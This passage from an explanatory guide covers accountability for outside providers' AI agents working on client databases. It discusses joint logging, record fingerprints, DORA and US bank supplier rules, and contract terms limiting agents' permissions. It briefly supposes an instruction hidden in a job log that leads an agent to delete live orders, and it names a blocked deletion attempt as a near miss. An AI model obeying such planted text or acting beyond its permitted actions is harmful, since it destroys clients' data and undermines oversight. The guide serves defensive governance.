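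Suppose the 01:14 request had deleted the live orders. The client's log would show a valid token and an accepted command. That is consistent with at least three explanations:

- The technician asked for the wrong database.
- The agent followed a mistyped address.
- Someone hid an instruction in the job's log.

Each of the three explanations requires a different response. A hidden instruction, for example, would mean finding the attacker and warning the other 39 clients immediately. Who pays may also depend on the explanation. Only the provider's half of the record can show which explanation is true, and the provider has an interest in the answer.

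The provider's own log may also record a successful rebuild, because the command succeeded, and contain nothing about the missing orders. The provider could then make the same mistake at the next client.

Having both companies' logs is not enough if nobody can match their entries. If the provider ran three jobs with one credential between 01:00 and 01:20, and the two companies' clocks differ by a few minutes, the timestamps won't show which job sent a given request. The simplest remedy is to put the client's ticket number in every request, so that it appears in both logs. The client's server should also check that the ticket is open and belongs to that agent, because the agent could attach the wrong number.

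When an agent works under a technician's account, the client's log shows the technician's name whether the technician typed the command, the agent sent it, or someone used a stolen password. The client therefore can't count the agent's mistakes separately, and can't block the agent without also blocking the technician.

The provider may be unwilling to hand over its half of the record, because prompts and results can contain confidential instructions or other clients' data. OpenAI also warns that collecting everything an agent reads can create privacy obligations, and recommends keeping references and details of decisions while redacting sensitive content. One compromise is for the provider to send the client a fingerprint of each night's record, like the one that SUDP makes of an approved operation:

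$$h = H(\text{record}).$$

The fingerprint $h$ reveals practically nothing about the contents of a long record. If a dispute arises, the provider must produce a record that gives the same $h$. This check exposes any later changes but doesn't prove that the record was complete or accurate when the provider made it.

### Finance as a test of binding rules

Banks have relied on outside technology companies for decades, and their regulators have more detailed rules on this than most other regulators do. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European regulators are now examining banks' use of agents and their ability to recover from serious disruption.

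The EU has a binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025. It has no special rules for agents. It covers digital and data services that outside companies provide on an ongoing basis, which would include a provider that maintains a bank's databases with an agent. Under DORA:

- The bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations, whoever does the work.
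- It must keep a register of its contracts for these services.
- Each contract must set out both sides' rights and duties in writing, including the supplier's duty to help when an incident affects the service.
- If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank rights to inspect and audit the supplier, require notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and provide for an orderly exit.

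A bank can therefore insist on much of what the database client would have to negotiate for. But DORA doesn't specify how the bank and the supplier share a loss. A supplier might also argue that a new model doesn't materially affect the service, so a careful bank would mention model changes explicitly in the contract.

US guidance is looser and is about to change. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), which describes sound practice for every stage of a bank's relationship with an outside company. On 11 September 2026, these three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a replacement. They plan to withdraw the 2023 guidance once the replacement is final. Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party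 Risk Guidance* (2026) reports that they have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December.

| | DORA | US guidance of 2023 | US proposal of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Yes | No | No |
| Contract terms | Sets a minimum | Lists factors to consider | Drops the lists |
| Inventory of suppliers | Required for technology services | Expected for all suppliers | "May be useful" |
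| Bank still answers for outsourced work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the agencies' proposal concentrates on serious financial risks and breaches of law. A bank could accept a new supplier that has little history or can't share some information, if it judges that other factors compensate. Examiners would take the bank's "reasonable judgment" into account. This should make it easier for small agent companies to win banks as customers, but it may also make it harder for a bank to get an agent's records, because the supplier can reply that the regulators don't expect them.

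The proposal's definition of a higher-risk relationship is also an awkward fit for agents. As Morrison Foerster summarises it, a relationship is higher-risk if its *disruption* could lead to a non-trivial breach of law or material financial harm. An agent could do that kind of harm without any disruption to the supplier's service, for example by sending customers' records to the wrong company.

Suppliers' secrecy is already a problem for banks. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that regulators think the companies that run banks' central systems sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them. Small banks especially may lack the bargaining power to demand more. The FDIC wants to help create an independent body that would certify whether bank suppliers meet the guidance, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish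 Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). One certificate could save hundreds of banks from repeating checks, but it couldn't cover the permissions that each bank gives the agent.

US regulators have also started to address agents directly. They revised their model risk guidance in April 2026, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. In November, the OCC published a framework to help bank examiners assess such systems (OCC, 2026). It bases risk on the consequences of failure, the authority the bank delegates and human oversight, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

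Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before deploying an agent: what the agent is and isn't for, who may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework also covers outside agents that reach a bank through the bank's own channels. But it imposes no requirements, so a US bank that wants these protections from a supplier has to put them in its contract.

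### What a client should require before granting access

Clients outside finance usually have only their contracts to rely on. The provider and client in the repair example could agree on terms like these:

| Requirement | Possible term for the nightly repair | How the client can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One person at each company, with a deputy who can act at night | Call both numbers at 02:00 |
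| Permitted actions | Read the job's log and rebuild the test copy, and nothing else | Try a forbidden action with the agent's credential |
| Notice of changes | 14 days' notice of a new model, tool or subcontractor | Compare the versions in the provider's records |
| Incident reports | First warning within an hour, further details within a day | Run a drill with an invented incident |
| A way to stop the agent | The provider stops the work and the client cancels the access, both within five minutes | Do it during a harmless job |
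| Liability and insurance | A higher cap for failures inside the provider's systems, and no AI exclusion in the relevant policy | Read the policy, not just the certificate |

The contract term on changes should cover how data is handled as well as how the agent behaves. Anthropic's terms allow it to keep and review what customers send to models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it had previously agreed to keep nothing. An agent provider could therefore break a confidentiality promise to its clients just by switching to one of these models.

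The contract also needs to define "incident" to include harm caused by an agent with a valid credential. The definition in OpenAI's guide covers any failure or misuse that creates an unauthorised effect or plausibly could, including near misses such as an attempt to delete live data that the database blocked.

A bank in the EU should set its supplier a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than its own. DORA's reporting standards give the bank four hours to notify its regulator after classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Cloudflare waited three days to hear that Drift had revoked its credentials. A delay like that would leave the bank's customers exposed, even though the 24 hours start only when the bank learns of the incident.

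Such terms don't seem to be standard yet. Business of Tech predicts that, by the end of 2027, a widely publicised incident affecting several clients will lead customers to demand written inventories of agents' identities, limits on their permissions and recovery targets. It also recommends that contracts specify the maximum age of a backup, since even a backup that nobody can delete may be months old.

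A small client may be unable to change a large provider's contract, but it can reduce its potential loss by limiting what the agent can access. Suppose the provider's liability is capped at $60,000. If the agent's credential opens only a test copy that would cost $2,000 to rebuild, the cap is 30 times the direct loss. Letting the same credential open the live orders might save a technician a night's work, but it would put $340,000 of the client's own money at risk.
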